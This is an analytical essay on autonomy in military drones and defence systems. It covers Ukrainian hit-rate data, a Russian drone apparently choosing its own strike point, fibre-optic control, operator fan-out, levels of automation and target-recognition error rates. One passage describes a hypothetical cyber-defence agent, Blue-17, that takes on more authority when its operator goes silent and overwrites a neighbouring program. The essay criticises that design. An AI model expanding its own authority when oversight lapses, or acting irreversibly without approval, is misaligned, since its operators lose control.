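The published hit rates come from people with different reasons for counting hits. Hunder's 2024 Reuters report, *Ukraine rolls out dozens of AI systems to help its drones*, quoted a Ukrainian official. CSIS interviewed frontline operators and companies. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* gives early results for the TFL-1. A January 2026 DroneXL article repeats figures from Chivers's reporting about drones backed by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

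| Drones | Hit rate | Who supplied the figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flown by hand, 2024 | 30–50%; as low as 10% for new pilots | Ukrainian official, to Hunder |
| Flown by hand, early 2025 | 10–15%; 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | Frontline operators, to CSIS |
| With autonomous navigation, early 2025 | 70–80% | CSIS, from its research |
| TFL-1, trial launches | 10 out of 10 | Early tests, in UAS Vision |
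| TFL-1, first 20 combat uses | About 50% | Ukraine's 412th Nemesis brigade, in UAS Vision |
| Schmidt-backed drones, 2025 | Over 70% | The New York Times, in DroneXL |

Guidance very probably helps, but the size of the gain is uncertain. None of these figures comes from a test in which the same pilots attacked the same targets with and without guidance. The rates for hand-flown drones may count many that never got near a target, while a manufacturer may count only those that locked onto one. The brigade's figure is the most informative because it comes from a user in combat, but 10 hits in 20 attempts is consistent with a true hit rate anywhere from 30% to 70%. The drop from 100% in trials to 50% in combat is a good reason to discount other results from test ranges.

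In September 2026 Ukraine tested drones from seven companies under identical conditions, as the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine describes in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. Each drone had to fly 2 km, lock onto a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Six of the companies passed by hitting the vehicle at least twice in three attempts.

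This test is lenient for any one product. A module that hits half the time has a 50% chance of passing, and one that hits 80% of the time has a 90% chance. The overall result is stronger evidence, because if all seven modules hit only half the time, six or more would pass in only about one in 16 such trials. The ministry does not mention jamming in its description, but taking the pilot's hands off the controls has much the same effect as cutting the command link.

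The Fourth Law told CSIS that its module costs $50 to $100. Attack drones cost as little as $400, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*. A pilot who hits 15% of the time with $400 drones spends about $2,700 on drones per hit. Adding a $100 module and matching the Nemesis brigade's 50% hit rate would lower that to $1,000. A skilled pilot who hits 40% of the time without the module already spends $1,000 per hit, so at a 50% hit rate the module would reduce the number of flights per hit but not the cost.

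Guided drones were rare in 2024, when Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones out of nearly 2 million drones in total, according to CSIS. DroneXL reports that The New York Times put the number of fielded systems at more than 80,000 by January 2026, including over 50,000 Underdog guidance modules. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates large-scale use on short-range FPV drones to 2025. Fixed-wing drones that attack supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front followed in spring 2026. In September the ministry counted more than 70 different AI and computer-vision systems in use for strikes. It also told LB.ua that more than 200 companies were making AI drones (*У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі*, 2026).

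The ministry also said that successful AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold since the start of the year. Total successful drone strikes nearly doubled, from 105,800 in January to 200,218 in June, according to ministry figures cited in *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026* (Hodunova, 2026). AI-guided strikes therefore make up a much larger share of the total, perhaps five times as large. But the ministry gave no starting number for AI-guided strikes, so their share could have risen from 1% to 5% or from 10% to 50%.

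Axe argues that terminal guidance has largely solved the jamming problem. That is plausible when a pilot has already seen the target, but terminal guidance does not help when jamming or distance cuts the link before the pilot has seen one. Both armies have begun testing drones that choose their own targets.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about 14 km from the front. It killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. In August The New York Times reported that an experimental AI system had guided the drone. The newspaper relied on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage from this and other attacks in the city.

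The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing model that Russia mass-produces. According to Meduza (2026), a Russian news outlet in exile that summarised the investigation, it flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Inside, investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin consumer minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said the computer in the drone that struck the city had no encryption, so experts could read its contents. The experts found stored pictures of the terrain, which would let the drone navigate by landmarks, and code that showed which kinds of object it was trained to recognise and attack.

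The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 gives the most detailed retelling, in *Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*. Human operators had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station. According to the experts and officers, once the drone was near the station it chose the exact object to hit by itself, most likely propane tanks. It flew into a wall before reaching them and exploded, and the fragments killed the three people.

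Much of this remains inference. The drone hit a wall, so its intended target cannot be determined from the point of impact. Officials showed reporters the remains of two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the part inside was a Jetson Orin. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Outlook India (2026) reports that Russia has not publicly confirmed using autonomous targeting.

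A missing antenna proves little by itself, because a drone that follows a fixed route does not need one either. The New York Times argued that such a drone would not need an Nvidia chip. But a drone that compares its camera's view with stored pictures of the ground also needs a computer, even if it never selects a target. The recognition code is the best evidence for telling the two explanations apart, but the public knows of it only from the Ukrainian side. Still, the account fits a pattern of similar reports. Before the strike, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian government adviser on radio technology, had warned of a Molniya equipped with only a camera and a computer, as Digi24 reported in *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. He later told an interviewer that Russia had used the AI-driven V2U against petrol stations in Kharkiv in May, according to Gwara Media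 (2026).

Whether the Molniya was an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition depends on what counts as the target. If the target was the petrol station, the drone's operators selected it and the software only chose where to strike it. If each of the station's tanks was a separate target, the software selected the target. The Red Cross's definition fits more easily, because the operators could not know exactly which object the drone would strike.

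Jamming explains only part of the design. The petrol station was fixed and the operators knew where it was, so the terrain pictures were enough to bring the drone there without a radio link or satellite navigation. The drone was made to recognise a propane tank because hitting one would do more damage than a hit elsewhere on the site. Its radio silence also made it harder to detect, because many drone detectors work by picking up radio signals. "A drone detector no longer saves you," Beskrestnov had warned. Ukrainian crews could still shoot such drones down, and had done so in the same region in late June, according to sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026).

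The V2U may be a clearer case of a machine finding its own targets. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that it is likely a fully autonomous weapon, because captured examples lack the parts an operator would need to control them and the drones appear to select targets independently. Ukraine has run its own tests in occupied Crimea. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said the tests targeted fuel depots and military equipment and killed no civilians.

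### A cable instead of a radio

Armies can also counter jamming without giving the drone more autonomy. A fibre-optic drone unreels a thin glass cable as it flies, which carries commands and video between the drone and its pilot. Radio noise does not affect the cable's signal, hills do not block it, and radio detectors cannot pick it up. The pilot sees a clear picture until impact and can turn the drone away in the last second, which is not possible with terminal guidance once the link is lost.

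In 2024 and early 2025, fibre-optic drones looked like a better remedy for jamming than machine learning. The Institute for the Study of War reports that both armies struggled to make drones with machine learning work at the front and turned to producing more fibre-optic ones instead. Another of its reports lists fibre-optic drones among the weapons Russia has used against Ukrainian supply routes, so they are also useful some way behind the front.

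The cable can snag on trees, break, or tangle with the cables of nearby drones, and it makes sharp turns risky. The spool adds weight that could otherwise go to batteries or explosives. The drone can fly no further than the cable reaches, which is tens of kilometres at most. That is too short for the drones that Axe describes hunting convoys 150 miles behind the front.

Fibre-optic control is strong evidence that, within the cable's range, jamming does not force armies to let machines choose targets. It weakens even the case for terminal guidance, although a drone with terminal guidance is more agile and has no cable to break. But each fibre-optic drone needs its own pilot for the whole flight, so the cable does not ease a shortage of pilots.

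### When nobody answers

Software that defends computers against attack faces both problems at once. *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* (De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott, 2019) describes an imaginary program, Blue-17, that guards a soldier's phone. When it suspects malware, it requests instructions from its command centre. After about three seconds without a reply, it contacts two neighbouring programs. At ten seconds it stops waiting, and at twelve it blocks the malware's communications. When one of the neighbours then sends a suspicious reply, Blue-17 concludes that the enemy has taken over that neighbour and overwrites it with a copy of itself.

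De Lucia and colleagues made up the timings to illustrate the idea, but designers of any remotely supervised device must decide what it does when its operator doesn't answer. Blue-17 gains authority in that case, so an enemy can give it more freedom by jamming the link. On an uncrewed vehicle, the Trophy protection system reportedly shuts down when it loses its operator. Acting alone makes sense for blocking a suspicious connection because, unlike a missile strike, someone can undo it later. A commander who wants a weapon to continue without a link can usually approve a target before the link fails.

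### How many devices one person can direct

Ukraine is short of people as well as reliable links. The Cipher Brief reports that frontline units have only 50% to 60% of the soldiers they should have, and some have as few as 30%. Drone crews are also prime targets. One brigade reported losing up to 70% of its operators in a week to attacks by Rubicon, a Russian drone unit.

Operating drones from further away protects crews but does not by itself reduce the number of people needed. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. According to CSIS, people still controlled all the machines manually.

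Researchers who study how people work with robots use the term "fan-out" for the number of devices one operator can direct effectively. They estimate it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a device can run unattended before its performance drops too far. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with a device once it requires attention.

*fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1*

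Suppose a device runs well for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention. While it runs, the operator can attend to four others, so one operator can handle five devices, a fan-out of 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5.

In practice, devices also wait because the operator is busy elsewhere or needs a moment to remember what a device was doing. If each interaction involves 15 seconds of waiting, each device takes up 30 seconds instead of 15, and the fan-out falls to 60 ÷ 30 + 1 = 3.

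Suppose the fighting speeds up, so that a device left alone for more than 10 seconds runs into trouble. Even with no waiting, the fan-out falls to 10 ÷ 15 + 1, or about 1.7, so each operator can properly handle only one device. To get back to five, the operator would have to deal with each device in 2.5 seconds, which is enough time to click a button but not to think. The alternative is to automate more of the device's work so that it can again run unattended for 60 seconds.

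This is a sound argument for autonomy, but the formula does not show which tasks the device should take over. An FPV drone that flies 30 km at 100 km/h is in the air for 18 minutes, and its pilot steers throughout, so the fan-out is 1. If terminal guidance takes over for the last 500 metres, or 18 seconds, the fan-out rises to only about 1.02. Terminal guidance therefore solves much of the jamming problem but barely reduces the number of pilots needed.

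Automating the journey makes far more difference. If the drone flies itself to the target area and the operator spends only the last minute finding and selecting a target, the fan-out is 17 ÷ 1 + 1 = 18. A person still chooses every target, because the machine takes over only the steering, which had used up most of the operator's time.

That figure of 18 assumes that the drones arrive a minute apart. If they all arrive together, the last one must circle for 17 minutes, probably longer than its battery lasts. Each drone also needs a working link during the minute when the operator chooses its target. Fan-out therefore supports letting machines select targets mainly where links are unreliable at the far end of the flight, or where targets appear in bursts too large for the available operators and too varied to approve as a class.

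Better accuracy also saves operators time. CSIS reports that drones with autonomous navigation often need one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine. At 18 minutes a flight, eight attempts take a pilot 144 minutes and two take 36. CSIS also found that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day, so commanders have more people to choose from.

### Swarms

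Operators can direct far more devices if they give orders to groups. An operator who can manage five devices might manage five groups of 20, as long as the members of each group coordinate among themselves. Kott and Stump's commander does this by setting a task and letting 50 of 200 drones volunteer for it.

In the final exercise of the OFFSET programme, run by the US defence research agency DARPA at Fort Campbell in November 2021, one commander supervised a swarm of more than 100 air and ground vehicles around a mock town. The commander chose tactics from a prepared set, and the vehicles steered themselves. Julie Adams of Oregon State University and her colleagues estimated the commander's workload from wearable sensors. The estimates frequently crossed their threshold for overload, although the commander still completed the missions. No enemy was shooting at the swarm, so the vehicles would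 probably need more attention in combat.

Swarms closer to military use have been much smaller. British companies built a group of eight quadcopters in four months and tested it in Wales, according to izvestia.kiev.ua's *Україна допомогла Британії створити перший бойовий рій дронів на штучному інтелекті*, which retells a Telegraph report. The drones took off by themselves, and two scouted ahead while the others tracked a mock column of armoured vehicles. The swarm made a simulated bombing run after a human operator gave permission. The ratio was one operator to eight drones, not counting anyone who prepared or recovered them.

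In combat, the saving in personnel has been even smaller. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* (2025) describes Ukrainian attacks in which three drones decided together when and how to strike. The Wall Street Journal, which first reported these attacks, said that a typical crew was a planner, a drone operator and a navigator, or one person per drone. Without the software, the same mission would have needed nine people.

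The British ratio also depends on what the swarm finds. Eight drones following one armoured column need one approval. If they find eight separate trucks, the operator has eight decisions to make, which take two minutes at 15 seconds each. A truck driving at 50 km/h covers 1.7 km in that time, but the drones can follow it, so the delay uses battery power without losing the target, as long as the link holds.

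## Which functions to hand to the device, and how far

The eight British quadcopters took off, searched and tracked by themselves, but waited for a person's permission to attack. No single autonomy rating could capture that difference between functions. Engineers have spent decades trying to rate whole machines, and the problems they met explain why it works better to consider each function separately.

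### From ten levels to four functions

The best-known scale comes from research on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, examined how an operator and a computer could share control of an undersea vehicle's sensors and mechanical arms. Engineers usually summarise their ten levels like this:

1. The computer offers no help, and the person does everything.
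2. The computer lists all the options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

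A person is in the loop at level 5 and on the loop at level 6. From level 7 up, nobody can stop the first action, though someone who hears about it may be able to stop the next one.

Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the operator doesn't respond. With a working link and an attentive operator, they may well lead to the same decisions. If the enemy jams the link, a weapon at level 5 holds its fire and a weapon at level 6 attacks. The time allowed for a veto at level 6 also has to be long enough for somebody to use it. An officer facing six supersonic missiles has under two seconds for each, so level 6 would work much like level 7.

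*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) applies levels of automation separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. These levels differ among three weapons that news reports all call autonomous. A drone with terminal guidance rates high on acting but low on the other three functions, because the pilot searches the video, recognises a truck and chooses to attack it. Iron Dome with an operator in the loop rates high on everything except deciding, since its radar and computer work out where a rocket will land before anybody approves the interception. The V2U apparently rates high on all four.

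Under this model, designers pick a provisional level of automation for each function, then ask whether it would overload the people involved, leave them unaware of what is happening, make them too trusting or let their skills fade. They then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious its errors would be, and adjust the levels. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

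A low rating on deciding does not guarantee that a person is in charge, because the earlier functions determine what that person sees. If software filters a video feed and shows an officer only a suspicious truck, she chooses whether to attack it without seeing the bus behind it. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, describe how people gradually shift from making decisions to supervising them as AI systems take over ranking and filtering. The operator keeps formal authority but has fewer options and less time to consider them.

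### Why a Pentagon advisory board rejected levels

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommended that the Pentagon stop using levels of autonomy. The Board, which gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice, had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of such levels. It called the studies "counter-productive" because they focused on the computer, when the results depended on how the computer and its operator worked together.

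Levels of autonomy also implied that a vehicle could run at one setting for a whole mission. In practice it carries out several functions at once, and the division of work between person and machine differs by function and changes during the mission. According to the Board, Sheridan had intended the scale as a vocabulary for describing what a person and a machine were doing at a given moment, but officials had treated each higher level as a milestone. This encouraged them to buy impressive individual functions for machines that handled surprises badly and needed extra people to compensate.

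The Board's figures on drones show how work can shift to other people. Planners had expected to keep 20 drone patrols in the air and later wanted 85, around the clock. A single patrol commonly required about 170 people. The growing flow of data from Predator drones required 30% more analysts, yet only 5% of that data reached soldiers on foot. The armed forces were also neglecting mundane functions that already worked, such as automatic landing and returning to base after losing the link. The Board estimated that automating take-off and landing could save 30% of the Predator's operating costs.

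The Board proposed replacing levels with three ways of examining each design. Designers would first look at the people a function serves, from the vehicle's operator to the team leader and the mission commander. They would then divide the mission into its start, main part and end, since each needs different kinds of help. Finally, they would look for five trade-offs, in which improving one part of the design harms another. One trade-off is between efficiency and thoroughness. For example, a program might plan the quickest search of a wood and keep following that plan after the enemy has moved to a village.

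Pentagon research officials were still presenting this framework three years later, in Bornstein (2015), *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*. It is a good checklist, but it does not determine which functions a person should keep. The objection to levels applies less to Parasuraman and colleagues, who already rated functions separately, although their four ratings still need updating as a mission changes. The Board's reassurance that people supervise all autonomous systems to some degree is now harder to accept, because supervision of a V2U apparently ends at launch.

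### Who should hold the right to decide

Armies already have to settle which officer may decide what. Kott and Alberts asked the same question about machines, going through the main functions of military command.

The first function Kott and Alberts list, command, means setting goals, priorities and limits and assigning roles. People do this vaguely and leave a lot unspoken. A captain who tells a platoon to hold a bridge assumes the soldiers know not to shell the hospital beside it, but a machine has to be given that limit explicitly. Kott and Alberts expected machines to stick to stated goals and expose contradictions between them, while people would find the required precision "difficult and infuriating". They also expected machines to be bad at building trust and negotiating who does what.

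They were most optimistic about control, which means adjusting a plan as the situation changes. A machine is faster than a person and can overturn its previous decision more easily because it has no pride in it.

They expected mixed results in sensemaking, which means working out what is going on and choosing a response. People rely on familiar sources and favour reports that fit what they already believe. Machines can process far more data, detect conflicts in it and compare more options. But they interpret the data through existing models, which makes them worse at recognising something new or a clever deception. For instance, software might correctly count twelve tank-shaped objects in a field, while an analyst wonders why no tracks lead to them.

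Execution includes moving, firing and coordinating with other units. People had the advantage in coordination because they can bargain over scarce resources and interpret orders flexibly.

These were two experts' judgements in 2017, and some are now out of date. Language models now negotiate and produce explanations in ordinary language, although a fluent explanation may not match how the software reached its answer. Kott and Alberts were also too optimistic in expecting machines to handle information without bias, since software that learns from examples can learn the biases in those examples.

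Their rule for allocating decisions has lasted better. The person or machine making a decision should be competent to make it, have access to the information it requires and be able to interact with the other people and machines involved. Suppose a drone loses its link above a village and its camera then picks up a truck. The operator knows that a friendly platoon is due to arrive but can't see the truck, and the drone's software has no information about the platoon. Neither has the information needed to choose the truck as a new target. If the operator chose it before the link failed, the remaining decision is how to steer, and the drone has the skill and information to make that decision.

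### A program that may destroy software

Kott wanted soldiers to control munitions, but he was willing to let a software agent destroy malware by itself. *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense of the Future* (Kott, 2018) describes an agent that runs on the computer of a vehicle or weapon and hunts for malware there. Blue-17, the imaginary program on a soldier's phone, is an agent of this kind.

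Kott argues that the agent should work alone partly because communication links can break, but also because soldiers nearby are unlikely to have the skills or the time to help, and a force with thousands of networked machines would need far more specialists than it has. A person can still watch, direct and change the agent's actions whenever the link allows.

Subject to rules of engagement, the agent may delete or quarantine software, but only on the computer where it resides. It may copy itself to another friendly computer under exceptional conditions that people have specified in advance. Kott and Stump use these conditions to distinguish the agent from "good viruses", an old and much criticised proposal for helpful programs that spread by themselves.

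Confining the agent to one computer limits how far a mistake can spread, but the mistake can still be serious. Kott accepts that the agent may break the computer it protects or delete important data. He argues that commanders have to balance this risk against the death or destruction that the enemy could cause if the agent did nothing. He gives no formula, but the comparison is simple to write down. If *p* is the probability that a suspicious program really is malware, acting is better than doing nothing when:

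*p × harm the malware would do > (1 − p) × harm from attacking harmless software*

Suppose the malware would disable a vehicle for 60 minutes. Blocking a harmless program would cause a delay of 5 minutes, and deleting it would cause a delay of 240, because somebody would have to reinstall it. The agent should then block the program if the probability of malware exceeds 5 ÷ 65, or about 8%, but delete it only if the probability exceeds 240 ÷ 300, or 80%. At 50%, it should block the program and leave it in place.

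De Lucia and colleagues describe an agent, Blue-17, that does much the same. It cannot confidently identify a program as malware, so it first diverts the program into a decoy environment and monitors it. They also describe a less autonomous version that would refer doubtful cases to a human analyst.

Waiting for the analyst has a cost too. If *q* is the probability that an answer arrives during the wait, and the analyst's answer is always right, the agent should act immediately when:

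*p × extra harm from the delay > q × (1 − p) × harm from attacking harmless software*

Suppose the suspected malware has got past the block, the agent is now 90% sure that it is malware, and each minute of delay loses another 6 minutes of use if the agent is right. Waiting one minute then loses an average of 0.9 × 6, or 5.4 minutes. If a human has a 50% chance of answering within that minute, asking saves an average of 0.5 × 0.1 × 240, or 12 minutes, by avoiding the deletion of a harmless program, so the agent should wait. If jamming reduces the chance of an answer to 5%, the saving falls to 1.2 minutes and the agent should delete the program. If the block had worked, waiting would have lost almost no use, so a reversible step such as blocking can give a human time to decide on an irreversible one such as deletion.

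Blue-17's decision to overwrite its neighbour is harder to defend. Its only evidence is an invalid signature on one message, and an enemy could forge such a message to get a healthy agent overwritten. An enemy that had taken over Blue-17 could also use its power to overwrite to replace healthy agents with corrupted copies. The neighbour checks cryptographic credentials before it accepts the new copy, but a captured Blue-17 might hold valid ones. A safer rule would let Blue-17 ignore and report its neighbour, but leave the overwriting to a person or to several agents that agree.

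### Five questions for each function

The two inequalities also apply to other devices, with *p* as the probability that a device has correctly identified what it is about to act on. Nobody can measure all the terms in combat, but five practical questions cover them:

- How much time is there? This sets the harm from delay.
- Can somebody undo the action?
- How bad would a mistake be? Together with reversibility, this sets the harm from acting wrongly.
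- How cluttered are the surroundings? Clutter lowers the chance that the device has identified the right thing.
- How reliable is the link? This sets the chance of getting an answer.

Jamming affects only one of the two inequalities. It can reduce the chance of an answer to zero, which removes the reason to wait, but it doesn't change whether acting is better than doing nothing. If a drone has probably mistaken a tractor for a tank, for example, attacking is no better after it loses the link.

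For weapons, the arithmetic is only a guide. A commander cannot trade civilian deaths against lost minutes, and the law limits targets, area and duration whatever the result. The questions still give a sensible order for deciding. If mistakes are minor and reversible, the device can act alone even when a person would have time to decide, which frees that person's attention for something else. If mistakes are serious and a person can decide in time, the person should decide. If nobody can decide in time, a commander may authorise the action in advance, provided that the device can reliably recognise the permitted class of targets in those surroundings. Otherwise the device should hold off.

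| Device and function | Time to decide | Can someone undo it? | Serious error | Clutter | Link | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unattended sensor: reporting movement | Usually minutes | Yes, by correcting the report | Missed attack or false alarm | Animals, civilians | Often silent to avoid detection | Device |
| Supply vehicle: driving | Seconds for obstacles, minutes for routes | Not after a collision | Hitting a person | Low on empty tracks, high in towns | Intermittent | Device steers; person approves routes through towns |
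| Jammer: choosing a frequency and transmitting | Seconds against a nearby drone | Yes, but not a crash it causes | Cutting off friendly drones or a rescue call | Crowded radio bands | Its own noise may block it | Device, within approved frequencies, area and time |
| Missile interceptor: firing | Under a second to about a minute | No | Shooting down an airliner | Low over open sea, high near airports | Usually good, with the crew nearby | Person if time allows; otherwise pre-authorised |
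| Anti-personnel weapon: choosing a person and firing | Often minutes | No | Killing a civilian or someone surrendering | High | Varies | Person, for each target; no link, no new target |

The sensor gets the most autonomy, but only while people read its reports. If its classifications go straight to a weapon, a false alarm can cause an attack, so classification needs the same scrutiny as firing. The number of sensors also matters, because although a single malfunction is only a nuisance, a faulty update to 10,000 sensors could blind a whole sector at once.

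The hard part of automating the supply vehicle is deciding what it should do when it gets stuck or loses its link. According to Kott, such vehicles in 2018 mostly needed remote drivers and low speeds, except on well-ordered roads or when following a leader. He expected those of 2035 to 2050 to cross rubble and forest quickly, recharge themselves and right themselves after a fall. Stopping is usually the safe response when a vehicle can't determine how to proceed, but a vehicle that stops under fire may lose its cargo or passengers. Whoever plans the trip should choose the response for each stretch of road.

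An action that somebody can switch off can still do harm. A jammer that transmits on the wrong frequency for ten seconds, for example, may cause a friendly drone to crash. Crews can reduce that risk by reserving some frequencies for their own side.

The interceptor's surroundings can matter more than the machine itself. Over an empty sea, a rule based on speed and direction can identify an anti-ship missile fairly well. Near an airport, the officer also needs to check for civilian flights, and a commander who cannot give the officer time to do so should restrict where the interceptor may fire.

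The best argument against requiring human approval for every anti-personnel shot comes from ambushes. A soldier who fires a rocket-propelled grenade from close by leaves the vehicle's crew no time to approve anything. But software that fired before the soldier did would have to distinguish him from a farmer carrying a pipe. An active protection system has an easier task, because it only has to recognise a grenade already in flight. Automating this defence protects the crew without giving software the choice of whom to shoot.

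Some offensive functions pass the test once a person has chosen the targets. Kott expected future munitions to divide several authorised targets among themselves and to manoeuvre around countermeasures. If an officer has approved four missile launchers as targets, which munition hits which launcher matters little to the people at risk, but adding a fifth launcher would be a new decision.

### Changing the division during a mission

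Which functions to hand over, and how far, depends on the surroundings and the communications link, so the answer can change within an hour. A supply vehicle might drive itself out of the base, hand control to a person at the edge of a village and take over again on the other side. Engineers call this adjustable autonomy. The Defense Science Board expected people and computers to exchange roles throughout a mission, and suggested that planners decide before it starts what may be delegated and within what limits.

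Someone also has to decide whether a person must change the settings or a preset condition can trigger the change, such as the loss of a link or a drop in the software's confidence. For weapons, a reasonable general rule is that the device may reduce its own authority but only a person may increase it. Otherwise an enemy could increase the device's authority by jamming the link, as with Blue-17.

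Reducing a device's authority during a missile raid can itself be dangerous. If a ship's defences reverted to human approval because their software's confidence dropped, the crew might have ten seconds to understand the problem and fire. The commander should settle the mode and its limits before the raid, when there is still time to check for friendly aircraft.

The right to change a device's settings should also depend on a person's competence and information. An infantryman next to a vehicle can see a child that its sensors have missed, so he should be able to stop its weapon. But he probably does not know enough about the wider battle to add to its list of targets.

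Several recent proposals from the US National Defense University would build such changes into the whole command system. *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (Annett et al., 2026) describes three arrangements. Keeping people in the loop provides legal clarity and control over escalation, while putting them on the loop lets machines take the initiative under supervision. People "near the loop" continuously influence the system's goals, its thresholds and how it frames its options. Authority would move between these arrangements as the tempo, uncertainty and risk of escalation changed. The paper calls this synthesized command and control, or SYNTHComm.

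INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* would allow more latitude for systems that collect intelligence or classify sensor data, but would require immediate human evaluation and approval for designating and engaging targets. This largely matches the two ends of the table. Requiring approval for every engagement would rule out active protection systems, so the rule needs an exception for pre-authorised defences against projectiles.

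A later proposal by two of the same researchers relies less on the final approval. In *Synthesized Command & Control* (Breaking Defense, 2026), Annett and Giordano argue that asking a person to approve or veto a particular strike comes far too late in the process. They define authority as something that engineers continuously build into the system. They are right that an officer who sees only the last recommendation has little control over how the software produced it. But earlier influence cannot replace the final check when the situation has changed since someone set the thresholds, for example if a civilian car pulled up beside the target a minute ago.

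Spreading authority across a system also makes it harder to say who is responsible for a mistake. In the second part of *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano attribute the risk to weakened oversight and diffuse responsibility as well as to autonomy. Any such design would therefore need to record who set each threshold and who changed it.

In *A Framework for Adaptive Human-AI Teaming in Military Contexts*, Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) apply SYNTHComm to the US Army's formal planning process, giving people and AI complementary roles. Planning is an easier setting than combat because a staff usually has time to question the software's output.

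In a fast crisis, the conditions that are supposed to shift authority between human and machine may conflict. Suppose a ship's radar picks up several aircraft approaching from a country that is not yet at war. The short time available favours letting the machine act, while the risk of starting a war favours requiring human approval. Annett names both considerations but does not rank them, and the ship's commander would need that ranking before the aircraft appeared.

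## How well machines tell targets from everything else

A commander can approve a class of targets in advance only if the device can recognise that class. The Phalanx gun's targets are easy to recognise because radar can directly measure whether something is flying fast towards the ship. A drone looking for armoured vehicles has to recognise them in pictures, and the enemy has an incentive to make that difficult.

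### From image to target

When a drone searches farmland for tanks, fog, smoke or darkness may spoil its camera's image before any software runs. Distance also limits the image's detail. From 300 metres away, a camera with a 60-degree field of view covers a strip about 346 metres wide. If the software shrinks the image to 640 pixels across, a common size, each pixel covers roughly half a metre. A 7-metre tank is then 13 pixels long, and a person is three or four pixels tall at most.

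In the next step, detection, a neural network (a program trained on labelled examples) marks the parts of the image that probably contain an object. It can miss a tank hidden by branches, netting or a barn roof.

The program then classifies each object, for instance as a tank, a truck or a tractor, and assigns a confidence score. Inflatable decoys can mislead the classification. Unfamiliar surroundings can too, because the program may have learned to rely on the background. If nearly every tank in its training images stood on bare earth, it may miss one parked on snow.

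Finally, the software compares the result with a target profile that people have set, such as "tank, confidence above 90%, inside this area, before 18:00". Even a perfect classification may not be enough to identify a target. Russia and Ukraine both use the T-72 tank, so recognising the model doesn't establish whose tank it is. Its crew may also have abandoned it.

The recognition software has to run on a small computer that shares the drone's battery. Larger programs generally recognise more but take longer to analyse each image. At 100 km/h, a drone flies about a metre between images if it analyses 30 a second, and nearly six metres if it analyses five. A bigger computer behind the front could do the work, but the drone would need a radio link to it, and Kott ruled that out in 2018 because he expected the enemy to interfere with the link.

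### Why half the alarms can be false

Suppose the farmland contains 1,000 objects the drone might notice, and 20 of them are military vehicles. The detector finds 95% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of the other objects. It therefore flags 19 military vehicles and about 20 of the other 980 objects. Roughly half of the objects it flags are not military vehicles, even though it judged 98% of the 1,000 objects correctly.

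In general:

*share of flags that are correct = (targets × detection rate) ÷ (targets × detection rate + other objects × false-alarm rate)*

The number of other objects matters a great deal. The table uses the same detector and the same 20 targets in three places:

| Surroundings | Other objects | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly empty sea | 20 | 19 | 0.4 | 98% |
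| Farmland | 980 | 19 | 20 | 49% |
| Crowded town | 9,980 | 19 | 200 | 9% |

The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.02%, or one object in 4,700, for nine out of ten flags in the town to be correct. The rate would more likely rise, since a town has many buses, excavators and delivery vans half hidden behind walls. A commander can increase the share of correct flags without changing the software by confining the search to a road that only military convoys use.

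The same arithmetic affects confidence scores. Suppose a manufacturer adjusts its software on test images, half of which show targets, so that a score of 94% is right 94% of the time. The odds that an object with that score is a target are about 16 to 1. On the farmland, there are 49 other objects for every target, which cuts the odds by a factor of 49, to about 3 to 1 against. The display still shows 94%, but the chance that the object is a target is 24%.

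A second check helps if its errors differ from those of the first. With the same error rates and independent errors, it would confirm 18 of the 19 real vehicles on the farmland and fewer than one of the 20 false ones. Two cameras looking at the same tractor are unlikely to make independent errors, so a radar or a closer look from another angle helps more. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes a scenario in which a reconnaissance vehicle watches a town full of moving objects. When more information is needed about a suspicious vehicle, the AI assistant recommends that the operator send a drone to look. A person can also check every flag, though 219 flags at 15 seconds each would take 55 minutes.

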